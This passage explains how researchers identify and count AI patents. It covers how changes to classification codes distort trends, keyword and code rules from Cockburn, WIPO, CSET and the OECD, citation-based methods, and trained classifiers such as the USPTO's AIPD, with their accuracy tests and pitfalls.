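The second transformer patent is a small example of the difference. In each row, the printed code became the right-hand code under the 2023 revision.

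| Subject | Printed in July 2020 | Equivalent in the current scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | G06N 3/04 | G06N 3/04 |
| Learning methods | G06N 3/08 | G06N 3/08 |
| Combinations of networks | G06N 3/0454 | G06N 3/045 |

A search of the printed codes for G06N 3/045 would miss this patent unless it also matched longer codes beginning with the same digits. A search of current codes for G06N 3/0454 would find nothing, because the code no longer exists. A search for anything in G06N would find the patent in both tables.

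A classifier today would also not necessarily choose the equivalent codes. The scheme now has a group for encoder-decoder networks, and the transformer has both an encoder and a decoder. A classifier rereading the patent might add that group's code, perhaps as additional information, since the claims protect only the decoder. The USPTO definitions now name transformers and GPT-3 as examples under "combinations of networks", alongside much older designs such as Siamese networks, so transformer patents cannot be counted by code alone even under the current scheme.

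Printed codes are better for studying how examiners saw a technology at the time, and repeating an analysis with them gives the same result. But a long series of printed codes mixes dozens of editions of the scheme. Current codes classify patents from every year under one edition, except for any documents still awaiting reclassification, but they can change between downloads.

### A fixed code list over six years

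As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the annual number of patents on recognising objects in images rises steadily from 100 in 2019 to 150 in 2024. Until the end of 2021, they all receive an old code. In January 2022 the offices replace it with a new code, and contractors start reclassifying the older patents, working backwards. By the time a researcher downloads the data, the contractors have moved 75% of the patents from 2021, 50% of those from 2020 and 20% of those from 2019 to the new code.

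| Year | True number | Old code, as printed | New code, as printed | New code, current file | Either code, current file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 2020 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 55 | 110 |
| 2021 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 90 | 120 |
| 2022 | 130 | 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 2023 | 140 | 0 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 2024 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

A researcher who kept using a code list from 2021 would see the field vanish in 2022, while one who applied a 2023 list to printed codes would see it first appear in 2022. Most people would notice both errors, since real fields do not appear or disappear so suddenly.

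The partly backfilled series is more dangerous because it looks plausible, like the early growth of a successful technology. It climbs smoothly from 20 to 150, so the field seems to have grown 7.5-fold when it actually grew by half. If the researcher downloads the file again after the contractors have finished, the first three numbers will be 100, 110 and 120.

The errors are usually smaller in real data because an AI code list contains many codes and only some change at once. A list that includes G06N and G06K 9/00 but not G06V would show a dip in 2022, which an analyst could easily attribute to the pandemic or to a slowdown at the USPTO.

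Changes to the CPC codes for AI affected how USPTO economists updated the AIPD, the office's data set of AI labels. They had found training examples for the first version with searches that combined codes and keywords. In *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) report that the codes had changed so substantially that they could not directly reuse those searches, so they wrote new ones to find examples published from 2019 to 2023. The training examples from before and after 2019 therefore come from different searches, although the team followed the same approach and kept the additions to about 10% of each set of positive examples for all but one type of AI.

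### What happened to the old US classes

The CPC is too new to show the effects of several decades of revision, but the old US system has a long enough history. Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, compared the main class printed on each patent since 1976 with its main class in 2015. Of about 5.6 million patents, 7.35% had moved to a different main class. The share was about 40% for patents granted in 1976, around 10% for those from the 1990s and close to zero for the newest, which had been through fewer revisions.

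Class 706 is one example. When the USPTO created it in 1998, it moved in 1,270 patents that it had already granted. Of these, 966 came from a class on the organisation of information-processing systems, which the office later abolished. The oldest was a 1963 patent on an "adaptive neuron", originally in a class for electrical communications. A chart of the patents in class 706 as of 2015 therefore begins 35 years before the class existed. This helps someone studying the history of neural networks, since the 1963 patent does belong there, but it would mislead someone studying when the patent office recognised AI as a field.

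The USPTO has not always filled new classes thoroughly. It created a class for nanotechnology in 2004 and encouraged examiners to add older patents, but not systematically, so many important ones may be missing. Different researchers using this class have dated the first nanotechnology patent to 1975, 1978 or 1986.

Lafond and Kim also found that patents that changed class had received more citations, averaging 24.3 against 10.3 for the rest. Part of this gap arises because older patents have had more time to change class and to collect citations. A difference remained for most years when Lafond and Kim compared patents that had started in the same class in the same year. Patents in computing and electronics were also more likely than drug patents to move to a different broad field.

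Both findings are a concern for anyone who measures AI with an outdated code list, because AI is a fast-moving part of computing and the patents that such a list misses may well be the influential ones. The percentages do not carry over to AI research, however. Lafond and Kim studied only the main class of each patent, in a system with about 470 classes, while AI researchers typically use CPC subgroups, which are far narrower and probably change more often. The low rate for recent patents may also partly reflect that the USPTO was losing interest in a system it was about to replace.

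### Separating reclassification from real growth

The best evidence on CPC revisions comes from green technology. The CPC uses codes beginning with Y02 for inventions that help to limit or adapt to climate change. Barbieri and colleagues counted green patent families first filed between 1980 and 2016 in the 2019 and 2023 editions of Patstat, the EPO's worldwide patent database. Even the newest of these families were first filed more than two years before the 2019 edition came out, so most of the difference between the editions should come from changes in the records.

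The study separated two causes, reclassification and set expansion. Reclassified families were in the 2019 edition without a green code and had one in 2023. Set expansion covers families missing from the 2019 edition, probably because their patent offices had been slow to adopt the CPC.

| Green patent families, 1980–2016 | 2019 edition | 2023 edition | Added by reclassification | Added by set expansion |
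|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All offices | 1,412,363 | 1,814,580 | 151,617 | 175,732 |
| Families with a USPTO filing | 296,358 | 400,143 | 65,551 | 2,519 |

Excluding families added by set expansion, reclassification accounts for 9.2% of green families worldwide and about 16% of those with a US filing. Set expansion is large in Japan, China and South Korea but almost absent from the US figures, as expected given that the US office helped create the CPC. Reclassification and set expansion together explain about two thirds of the increase in the US row. The rest may include inventions whose owners added a US filing too late for the 2019 edition.

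Reclassification changed the counts for recent years most. It added more than 16% to families first filed in 2016, while the additions were low and stable for those filed before the 2000s. In the 2019 edition, green inventions with a US filing peaked around 2012 and then declined. Economists had offered explanations for the decline, including shale gas and oil prices. In the 2023 edition, the decline is much weaker and the count rises again from about 2015. Part of the difference is due to truncation in the 2019 edition, which had less time to collect recent filings, but new codes also contributed.

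Barbieri and colleagues measured a third effect, which comes from how researchers select inventions. Many studies count only those that pass a quality test, such as having at least one citation or filings in several countries. Depending on the test, this removed between 42% and 93% of green families. That is far more than reclassification added, so a paper that adjusts for new codes can still be distorted more by an arbitrary quality filter.

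For AI patents in US data, late adoption of the CPC hardly matters, but reclassification can matter a great deal. The 16% figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect of reclassification. Across all technologies, only 2.2% of patent families changed at the level of CPC classes, about a quarter of the green rate. Green codes are tags added to a patent's ordinary codes, and what counts as green depends partly on politics, as with nuclear power, whereas AI codes mostly describe how an invention works. Much of the revision in AI has also taken place within G06N, where it cannot change a count of the whole subclass.

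The same method would work for AI. A researcher could apply one list of AI codes to the same patents in saved copies of the current-code table from before and after January 2022, then count how many patents entered or left the AI set. Researchers without saved copies would have to use printed codes in place of the earlier edition.

### Correcting for drift

One option is to freeze the scheme by choosing a single edition and using the codes patents had under it. This works well for a closed historical period and lets others reproduce the result exactly. The resulting series cannot be extended, because nobody assigns the old codes to new patents. A series frozen at the end of 2021 has no computer-vision patents from 2022 onwards unless the researcher classifies them.

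Researchers can get around this with concordance tables, which list the new code or codes for each old one. The offices provide for such a table in each Notice of Changes, and another links the CPC to the IPC. A table is enough when one code becomes one other code, but when a code splits, it doesn't show which old patents belong under which new code. If an old code with 100 patents becomes codes A and B, and 70% of new patents go to A, a researcher might assign 70 of the old ones to A. But the technology may have changed. If only 40 of the old patents belong in A, the estimate is 30 too high, and A's growth since then looks too small.

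Researchers can avoid splitting anything by grouping related codes into a family and counting a patent once if it has any of them. This produced the correct final column in the invented example, and the offices recommend in their warnings that users search the old and new groups together. The method fails when the old code also covered other subjects. Suppose the old image code had included 40 patents a year on unrelated subjects, which the offices sent elsewhere in 2022. With printed codes, the family would fall 19%, from 160 patents in 2021 to 130 in 2022, even though the field was growing. G06K 9/00 has this problem because it included general pattern recognition as well as images. A family that combines it with G06V also needs G06F 18/00, and then it no longer measures computer vision alone.

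The remaining option is to rerun the whole series on the latest file whenever new data come out. Every patent is then classified under the same edition of the scheme, and the patent offices have done the sorting. This is probably the best default for AI, provided that the researcher first checks for warnings and leaves out or groups any code that has one. But published figures for past years will change, which is awkward for a government that has set a target based on them. The offices may also never assign a new code to all the old patents it should cover, as with nanotechnology.

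Barbieri and colleagues recommend stating the exact version of the data set, which takes one sentence and lets readers work out which codes were in force. A monthly plot around each revision takes little more work. A sudden step on the date of a revision almost certainly comes from the codes, because research does not change direction every January 1. A slow backfill leaves no such step, so detecting it requires two saved copies of the data or a method that does not depend on codes.

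## Finding AI patents with codes, keywords and citations to research

Searching by classification code misses AI inventions whose codes describe only their application, such as a hearing aid that contains a neural network. Many researchers therefore also search for keywords, while others look at which research papers a patent cites. These methods are all rule-based, meaning that a person decides in advance what a document must contain and a computer checks every document for it.

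### Building a rule

The researcher first chooses patent classification codes. G06N 3/02, for neural networks, is an easy choice. G05B 13/02, for electric control systems that adjust themselves, is a harder one because it covers both AI and much older engineering.

The next step is to choose terms and decide where to search for them. A title usually states the subject of the invention, whereas a long description may mention neural networks only as one of ten techniques the inventor could have used. The form of each term also matters, because a search for the exact phrase "neural network" misses "neural net", while the stem "recogni" finds both "recognition" and "recognising".

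The researcher then has to combine the two lists. The table shows invented results for 1,000 documents, of which 100 contain AI.

| Condition | Documents labelled | AI documents among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Has a listed code | 70 | 55 | 79% | 55% |
| Has a listed term | 90 | 65 | 72% | 65% |
| Has either | 115 | 77 | 67% | 77% |
| Has both | 45 | 43 | 96% | 43% |

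Requiring both an AI code and an AI keyword produces a list with few false positives but misses more than half of the AI documents. One compromise is to accept narrow codes such as G06N 3/02 on their own and broad ones such as G05B 13/02 only alongside an AI term. Terms can also be given different weights. *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies* (D'Alessandro, 2025) describes a study that classified job advertisements as AI-related if they listed either one specific AI skill or two generic ones.

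Finally, a reviewer reads a sample of labelled and unlabelled documents, finds the codes and terms that cause errors, and revises the rule. Precision and recall should be measured on a fresh sample, because testing the rule on the documents used to correct it would overstate its accuracy.

### Searching titles

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern wanted to know whether deep learning was becoming a general-purpose research tool, so in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2019) they divided AI into learning, symbolic systems (programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules) and robotics.

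They began with the 7,347 US patents granted from 1990 to 2014 in two classes of the old US classification system, 706 for artificial intelligence and 901 for robots. A search of patent titles for 38 terms found 8,640. After they removed duplicates, 13,615 patents remained, so the two sets had only about 2,400 in common.

| Field | Some of the title terms | Patents |
|---|---|---:|
| Learning | machine learning, neural network, decision-making | 3,832 |
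| Symbolic systems | natural language processing, pattern recognition, image matching | 3,930 |
| Robotics | robot, computer vision, sensor data fusion | 5,524 |

If extended to 2019 and 2020, the title search would find both transformer patents from those years, because their shared title ends in "neural networks". Some keywords are on questionable lists, though. "Logic theorist", the name of a 1956 program that proved theorems by manipulating symbols, is on the learning list. "Pattern recognition" is on the symbolic list, although neural networks have been used for it for decades.

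Cockburn and colleagues used the same search terms to collect patents and scientific papers, but robotics accounts for 41% of the patents and only 22% of the papers. They also used class 901 to collect robot patents regardless of title, and had no equivalent for papers, which probably explains part of the gap. They describe many industrial robots as "highly sophisticated numerically controlled machines" with little AI content. Excluding the whole robotics group for this reason would leave 8,091 patents.

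### WIPO's lists and CSET's narrower version

WIPO (2019) combined classification codes with phrases and found more than 340,000 AI-related patent applications. WIPO's *PATENTSCOPE Artificial Intelligence Index* publishes the lists of codes and phrases for an equivalent search. They are grouped in three separate ways: by the AI technique an invention uses, the function it performs (such as computer vision or speech recognition), and the field where it would be used.

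The neural-network list goes well beyond G06N. It includes codes for neural networks that control gearboxes, vehicle suspensions, engines and electric motors, so it can find inventions that use a network without describing a new one. However, WIPO put the code for neural networks in hearing aids, H04R 25/507, in the telecommunications list, which is one of the lists for fields. These lists contain codes as broad as A01, which covers all of agriculture, so they are only useful for sorting patents that already count as AI. A hearing-aid patent with this code would still need a suitable phrase in its text to count.

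In *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, Thomas and Murdick (2020) adapted WIPO's method for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), using a narrower set of codes and keywords to get a smaller, more focused set of patents. They labelled as AI 287,532 documents published worldwide between January 2000 and March 2020. Four fifths of these documents were published applications, and the full set belonged to 155,770 patent families.

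CSET kept WIPO's three dimensions and added some newer categories, including semiconductors and nanotechnology. A patent family can appear in several categories. For example, a machine learning system for controlling a self-driving car by voice would count under machine learning as a technique, speech processing as a function and transportation as a field. Researchers can therefore separate the spread of a technique from the growth of one application, but the category totals add up to more than the number of inventions.

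### The OECD's semi-automated method

The OECD first set out its method in *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence* (2020). According to D'Alessandro, its keywords fell into three groups: generic terms, AI approaches and AI applications.

The revised method in the OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) also combines keywords with CPC groups, but its designers wanted both lists to be easy to update, particularly for generative AI. According to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts (2025), the OECD team analysed the text of recent scientific papers to find new AI terms, then looked for CPC groups that appeared together with AI terms in patent titles or abstracts. Experts checked the candidates. The OECD's acknowledgements list patent examiners from Australia and France among those who helped with validation.

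Suppose 2% of all patents have an AI term in the title or abstract, but 40% of those in one CPC group do. That group is a strong candidate. The method is only semi-automated because an expert might still reject the group. This could happen if the term were "transformer" and the group covered electrical equipment, since a transformer is also a device for changing voltage.

The team can update the lists by repeating the process with newer papers. Once researchers widely use a phrase such as "large language model", it can enter the word list and help identify CPC groups where chatbot inventions are accumulating. The process would work less well for a field whose patent lawyers avoid AI terms in titles and abstracts, because its codes would never become candidates.

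An annex to the OECD's paper compares the new method with the earlier one. New terms and codes add patents, while expert review can remove some. Most of the additions should be recent, because few people wrote about generative AI before the late 2010s. Joining an old OECD series to a new one would therefore probably overstate recent growth. The OECD applied the method to international applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, but researchers can also use it on US data.

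The OECD's *What technologies are at the core of AI?* used keywords and technology classes to find AI patents protected in the United States from 2000 to 2018. It then identified a "core" by counting how many later AI patents cited each one. The core patents were more general than other patents and tended to cover a broader range of technology. Because the citing patents also had to count as AI, an error in the lists of keywords or classes could affect both which patents were eligible for the core and how they ranked.

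### Citations to AI research

A patent can also count as an AI patent if it cites AI research, whatever its own codes and wording. The researcher starts with a set of papers classified as AI, matches them to the references in patents, and labels every patent with a match as AI. Hötte and colleagues did this for US patents granted from 1990 to 2019, using existing data on citations from patents to papers. The data included conference proceedings, where AI researchers publish much of their work.

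They found about 178,000 patents this way, compared with 54,000 using their version of Cockburn's keywords. The transformer patent would probably qualify through its 30 distinct research references even if Google had given it a vague title.

The main weakness, as Hötte and colleagues acknowledge, is that citation habits differ between fields. In a field where patents mostly cite other patents, an inventor could use a neural network without citing a paper about one. Conversely, a medical patent might cite an AI paper only to describe an alternative that its inventors rejected. The method still needs a definition of AI, because someone has to decide which papers belong in the starting set.

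### A motor controller under each rule

Consider a controller that reads the speed of an electric motor from sensors and adjusts the voltage to keep it steady. Suppose there are three patents on versions of it:

- **Version A** uses a fixed formula and has the title "Motor control device".
- **Version B** has the same title but uses a neural network to choose the voltage, and its abstract mentions the network.
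- **Version C** works like version A, but its title is "Motor control using sensor data fusion", which means combining readings from several sensors.

| Rule | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockburn and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| WIPO | No | Yes | No |
| CSET | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| OECD (2025) | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Citations to AI research | Only if it cites an AI paper | Only if it cites an AI paper | Only if it cites an AI paper |

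Most people would say that only version B is AI. The Cockburn rule labels C as AI instead, because "sensor data fusion" is one of the rule's robotics terms and B's title contains no listed term. B would qualify only if the USPTO had also placed it in class 706.

WIPO's neural-network list includes H02P 21/0014, a code for controlling motors with neural networks, so B qualifies if the classifier assigned that code. B is less certain to qualify under CSET's method because Thomas and Murdick narrowed WIPO's lists, but the mention of a neural network in B's abstract should help under both that method and the OECD's. The motor code is also a likely candidate for the OECD's list, since patents with that code should often mention neural networks.

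Users would disagree more about a fourth version, in which the controller measures how the motor responds and retunes its own formula without machine learning. Engineers have built such controllers for decades. WIPO's list for control methods includes G05B 13/02, the code for self-adjusting systems, but the index gives no rule for combining codes with phrases. A user who accepted the code alone would label this controller as AI, while one who also required a phrase such as "neural network" would not.

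### Why fixed lists age

D'Alessandro argues that any scheme will fall behind unless researchers keep revising it. The most obvious reason is new vocabulary. WIPO's deep-learning list includes "lstm" and "gru", two designs common before the transformer, but not "transformer" or "large language model". By 2025, according to WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025*, large language models had overtaken generative adversarial networks (an older kind of model often used to make images) as the largest category of generative AI patents. WIPO has since described reasoning systems and inference-time scaling (giving a model more computation while it answers) as a new frontier for patenting.

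Adding the missing words can bring in patents unrelated to AI. "Transformer" on its own would match patents on power supplies, and "diffusion", the name of a method for generating images, would match chemistry patents. A researcher can require an AI code alongside such words, but would then miss AI inventions that have only application codes.

Changing fashions in how patents are written can raise keyword counts even when the keyword list stays the same. In US AI patents, the average number of technologies named per patent rose from about 2 in 2014 to more than 3.5 by 2023, according to the UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work*. The study takes this as a sign that inventions increasingly draw on more than one kind of knowledge, but lawyers may also have started listing more techniques to broaden their patents or make them sound current. Each extra term gives a keyword search another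 chance to find the patent, so the count could grow even if the inventions didn't change.

Codes can go out of date even faster than words. WIPO's machine-learning lists still include G06N 99/005 but not G06N 20/00, which replaced it in the month WIPO published its study. The phrases should still find many of the newer patents, which is a good reason to use both codes and words. Anyone extending the Cockburn study to recent patents has a bigger problem, because its rule uses old US classes.

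As with revised codes, a researcher who updates a list should apply the new version to every year of the data.

### The case for rules

Despite these problems, rules let anyone see why a patent counts as AI. A critic who thinks robots do not belong in the Cockburn data can remove class 901 and the robotics terms and count again. Rules are also easy to apply, because they require only a database search and no training examples.

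Rules also work across countries, because an international code can identify a Japanese or Chinese patent even if its text hasn't been translated. CSET has published its filters, and NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, uses them in *Worldwide granted utility patents in AI techniques, functional applications, and application fields*, which covers 2000 to 2022. Reusing the filters saves work and makes the figures easier to compare, but it also carries over any omissions in CSET's lists.

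Narrow rules are often precise, though D'Alessandro expects trained models to do better on both precision and recall. Whether a rule is precise enough depends on how people use the labels. CSET grouped the world's patents into clusters of related inventions and found at least one AI patent in 26.5% of them. A few false labels could inflate that figure considerably. If a rule mislabelled one in every 1,000 non-AI patents as AI, and these errors were random, about 39% of 500-patent clusters with no AI patents would appear to contain at least one. CSET also reports the share of AI patents in each cluster, which is much less sensitive to such errors.

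## Finding AI patents with trained classifiers

To train a classifier, a researcher supplies documents that clearly contain AI and documents that clearly do not, and a program learns which patterns of language separate them. Unlike a rule, which finds only the codes and words someone thought to list, the classifier can identify an AI patent that uses none of the usual terms, as long as its text resembles the AI examples. However, nobody can point to the word or code that made a particular patent count as AI.

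The best-known labels of this kind are in the USPTO's AIPD. The original covers patent documents published through 2020, and the revision, AIPD 2023, covers 15.4 million documents published through 2023.

### How the USPTO built its training examples

Toole, Pairolero and colleagues (2020) describe the original model in the supplement to the USPTO's *Inventing AI* (not IFI's article of the same name). They divided AI into eight component technologies and trained one classifier for each. The table shows the number of positive examples used for each classifier and the number of documents it labelled, out of 11.7 million.

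| Component | What it covers | Positive examples | Documents labelled |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Machine learning | Methods that learn from data | 959 | 149,278 |
| Evolutionary computation | Methods that imitate natural selection | 82 | 39,255 |
| Natural language processing | Understanding human language | 1,084 | 131,923 |
| Speech | Recognising words in sound | 763 | 74,648 |
| Vision | Extracting information from images and video | 803 | 314,575 |
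| Knowledge processing | Storing facts and deriving new ones | 661 | 705,012 |
| Planning and control | Making and carrying out plans to reach a goal | 1,451 | 769,171 |
| AI hardware | Hardware designed to run AI software | 2,659 | 400,547 |

A document counts as "any AI" if at least one classifier labels it, and 1.26 million documents meet that test. Only 12% of them have the machine-learning label. The categories for planning and control and for knowledge processing are much larger, and they include a good deal of older software and control engineering. Anyone who uses the "any AI" label to study the recent boom in machine learning is therefore mostly counting documents about other technologies.

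The positive examples are called the seed set. The team found seeds by searching four classification systems (the CPC, the international system, the old US classes and a commercial index) and generally keeping only documents that all four placed in the relevant area.

The team chose the negative examples, or anti-seeds, using a method that Abood and Feltenberger published in 2018. It first excluded the seeds' patent families, documents that the seeds cited or that cited them, and documents with CPC codes at least 50 times as common among the seeds as in the whole data set. It then excluded the families and citations of all those documents. For machine learning, these two steps removed about 532,000 documents. The team drew 15,000 anti-seeds at random from the remaining 11.2 million.

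This produces thousands of examples without anyone reading them, but few of them are borderline cases, such as the motor controller that retunes its own formula without machine learning. The seeds are documents that four classification systems agree on, and the anti-seeds are documents with no close link to any seed.

### From text to label

The original model uses the abstract and the claims but not the description, so a passing mention of neural networks in the description has no effect. It first converts each word into 300 numbers using word2vec, a program that gives similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. Two neural networks then process the abstract and the claims one word at a time, each updating a running summary, while a third part of the model processes citations. The model combines these outputs into a score between 0 and 1, which the team treated as the probability that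 the document belongs to the component.

A document counts as AI if its score reaches the prediction threshold, which the team set at 50%. A higher threshold would usually raise precision and lower recall because fewer documents would qualify.

The label does not depend on whether AI is the new part of the invention. For example, a hearing aid patent whose claims mention an ordinary neural network should count as an AI patent, even without a G06N code.

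### The test on 368 documents

To test the labels, Toole and colleagues had patent examiners who specialise in AI read 800 documents. These were 216 seeds, 216 anti-seeds and a random sample of 368 documents not used for training. Two examiners read each document, and a fifth examiner settled any disagreement over whether it contained AI.

The examiners agreed with 92% of the seed labels and 93% of the anti-seed labels, so the training examples were mostly sound. The results for the other 368 documents were much worse.

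| | Examiners: AI | Examiners: not AI | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model: AI | 15 | 22 | 37 |
| Model: not AI | 25 | 306 | 331 |
| Total | 40 | 328 | 368 |

Of the 37 documents the model labelled as AI, 15 were AI, a precision of 40.5%. It found 15 of the 40 AI documents, a recall of 37.5%. Its accuracy of 87% was lower than the 89% it would have scored by labelling nothing as AI. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 26% to 57% for precision and 24% to 53% for recall.

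The team also recreated two of the rule-based methods and tested them on the same documents. WIPO's combination of codes and phrases labelled six documents, four of which were AI, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 10%. The Cockburn rule labelled none. Toole and colleagues concluded that their model finds a broader set of AI patents than the rules do. That is fair for WIPO's rule, which found 4 of the 40 AI documents while the model found 15. The Cockburn result is weaker evidence because that rule labels only about one document in 220, so a random sample of 368 would contain one or two on average and could easily contain none.

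### Why a total can be right when most labels are wrong

The formula for correcting a raw count works because true number × recall and labelled number × precision both equal the number of real AI documents the classifier finds. So if precision equals recall, the labelled number equals the true number, however low both scores are.

Suppose there are 10,000 AI documents. With the original AIPD's recall of 37.5%, the model finds 3,750 of them. These make up 40.5% of the documents it labels as AI, so it labels about 9,260 in all. That total is only 7% too low, but about 5,510 of the labels are wrong and 6,250 AI documents are missing.

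A study that needs only the national total could tolerate errors that cancel overall, but a study of firms or fields needs them to cancel within each firm or field. Suppose chip design and medicine each have 1,000 AI documents, and the model labels 1,500 in chip design and 350 in medicine. The combined total of 1,850 is close to the true 2,000, but chip design appears to have more than four times as many AI documents as medicine.

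### What AIPD 2023 changed

The update replaced word2vec with BERT for Patents, a language model trained on patent text. Word2vec gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears, so "transformer" has the same numbers in a patent on power supplies as in one on translation. BERT for Patents takes the surrounding words into account.

Pairolero and colleagues also removed citations from the model. It could represent at most 50,000 cited documents, but the patents in the training data cited more than 760,000 different US patents, so it could cover fewer than 7% of them.

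The training data also changed. Graduate students at Florida International University labelled 1,147 documents near the decision boundary, where a simpler program's AI classifications were least certain. The team also added the documents that examiners had labelled for the original test, except those on which the two examiners disagreed, and new seeds published from 2019 to 2023.

The team gave the new examples extra weight because there were few of them. Only 31 of the students' documents were positive examples of machine learning, and each counted as much as about 480 anti-seeds. A mistake by a student could therefore affect the model far more than a mistake among the anti-seeds. About 90% of the boundary documents were published in 2018, which may make the model better at hard cases from that period than at older ones.

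Using the examiners' documents for training had another cost. The team could no longer use them as an independent test, so AIPD 2023 has no published precision and recall for a random sample of all patent documents. What the team did publish is a set of scores on training examples held back from the model, and these vary widely by component. The scores are given as F1, which combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high:

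F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Natural language processing scored 0.93 and machine learning 0.87, but knowledge processing scored 0.65 and evolutionary computation 0.23. Evolutionary computation had 101 seeds, and the examiners' documents added two more positive examples, so it had too few examples for its labels to be of much use.

### Where the two versions disagree

Together, the two versions label 2.63 million documents published through 2020 as AI. Both versions label 1.18 million of these. The other 55% are labelled in only one version, including 1.11 million that the update added and 332,000 that it dropped. For machine learning alone, 70% of the labelled documents are labelled in only one version.

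Few of these documents are borderline cases, with one score just above 50% and the other just below. In 42% of the machine-learning disagreements, one version gives a score of at least 90% and the other a score of at most 10%. A score of 95% therefore does not mean that the label has a 95% chance of being right, and a researcher who keeps only high-scoring documents would still include many to which the other version gives very low scores.

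Pairolero and colleagues had reviewers read 229 documents from 2019 that the two versions classified differently, about 30 for each component, to see which version was right more often. For "any AI", the update had 68% precision and 79% recall, compared with 50% and 21% for the original. These figures apply only to disputed documents and are based on just 30 of them. The update classified 19 correctly and the original 11. The team chose a year in which it expected the new training data to help, and describes the improvement as an upper bound.

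Each version missed machine-learning documents that the other found. The reviewers looked at 17 documents that only the update had labelled as machine learning, and all 17 were. They also looked at 11 that only the original had labelled, and 9 of those were machine learning, so the update had dropped some correct labels along with the wrong ones.

AI hardware was the one component that got worse. Of the 30 documents on which the two versions disagreed, the update classified 10 correctly and the original 20. Pairolero and colleagues suggest that this is partly because patents on AI software often describe the computer it runs on, and because many chips speed up both AI and other computing. The hardware classifier had scored 0.81 on the held-back training examples, so that test did not reveal the problem. The updated classifier also added 622,000 documents that the original had not labelled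 as hardware, more than for any other component. Researchers who use the "any AI" label would benefit from rebuilding it without hardware and evolutionary computation and checking whether their results change.

The team then did a second, larger review of 300 documents that the update had labelled as AI but the original had not. Three reviewers each read a different random batch of 100. One judged 59% of the labels correct and another only 20%, a much larger gap than chance differences between the batches would produce. Overall precision was 39%.

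This is well below the 68% from the first review. Pairolero and colleagues say this is because the reviewers were different and the second sample left out documents that only the original had labelled. The second reason should not matter, because documents that the update did not label cannot affect its precision. The choice of reviewers, the small size of the first sample and its restriction to 2019 are more likely causes.

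The gap between reviewers greatly affects the estimated total. The update found about 220,000 more AI documents than the original if 20% of the 1.11 million added documents contain AI, and about 660,000 more if 59% do.

### Choosing a threshold

At the 50% threshold, AIPD 2023 labels about one and a half times as many documents as the original. Its recall was higher than its precision in both the training scores and the first review. If that is also true of patents in general, the correction formula implies that the count is too high.

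Pairolero and colleagues tried to correct for this by raising the threshold. In the test on 368 documents, the original's precision and recall were equal at a threshold of 35%, so the team used the original's count at that threshold as its best estimate of the true number. The update gives the same count at a threshold of 81% for 2000 to 2014 and 90% from 2017 onwards, and the team suggests 86% as a compromise.

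The correction relies on the original's small test, in which 40 documents contained AI. Because the best threshold rises over time, any fixed threshold will also distort the trend. If the original's count is right, a threshold of 86% would make the count somewhat too low in the earlier period and too high in the later one. The team also points out that a threshold can match the original's count without labelling the same documents.

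The right threshold also depends on the research question. A researcher measuring how far AI has spread might accept more false positives to miss fewer AI patents, while one choosing patents for close reading would want the opposite. The data set includes the raw scores, so users can set their own threshold.

### Newer classifiers

Several research groups have since trained their own models. For *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) started from PatentSBERTa, another language model adapted to patents. They trained it on 80% of the USPTO's seeds and anti-seeds and tested it on the remaining 20%. The model had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%, which they compare with 40.5% and 37.5% for the original AIPD. It found none of the six positive test documents for evolutionary computation, so they left that component out of their analysis. They labelled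 876,668 US patents granted from 1976 to 2023 as AI.

Wu, Min and colleagues, in *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* (*Research Policy*), focused on improving the training labels. They drew on positive-unlabelled learning, a family of methods for data in which some positive examples are known and everything else is uncertain. A conventional classifier would treat the uncertain documents as negatives and so learn to reject any AI patents among them. Positive-unlabelled methods instead estimate which of these documents are probably negative. Wu and colleagues used CPC codes to help refine the labels, then trained a range of models. They report that these models substantially outperform existing approaches, including the USPTO's. They used the results to study how firms responded to ChatGPT.

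Like a code search, this refinement might exclude AI inventions that have only application codes. Wu and colleagues released their training data, source code and patent-level predictions (AIPat), so other researchers can check for this by having examiners read a random sample.

D'Alessandro trained two classifiers, one for learning and symbolic systems and one for robotics and autonomous systems. The seeds came from a list of 221 weighted terms taken from AI research papers, and the anti-seeds came from Abood and Feltenberger's method. Both classifiers had F1 scores above 0.90.

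### Easy and hard test documents

Fang and colleagues' comparison, in which their model appears more than twice as accurate as the USPTO's, uses scores from different kinds of document. Their model scored 97.0% on seeds and anti-seeds held back from training, while the USPTO's scored 40.5% on random documents outside the training sets.

Seeds are much easier to recognise than other AI documents. WIPO's rule found 63% of the sampled seeds but only 10% of the AI documents outside the training sets. The original AIPD model labelled over 95% of its seeds as AI but found 37.5% of the AI documents outside them.

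Toole and colleagues published results for each component, so the original model can also be scored on seeds and anti-seeds. The last row of the table shows how it scores with four anti-seeds for every seed, the ratio in Fang and colleagues' test.

| Model | Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original AIPD | Random documents outside the training sets | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Fang and colleagues | Held-back seeds and anti-seeds | 97.0% | 91.3% |
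| Original AIPD | Its own seeds and anti-seeds | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The model that Fang and colleagues criticise scores almost the same as theirs on this kind of test. The comparison somewhat favours the criticised model, because its training data included these documents. Even so, most of the gap between 40.5% and 97.0% probably comes from the choice of test documents.

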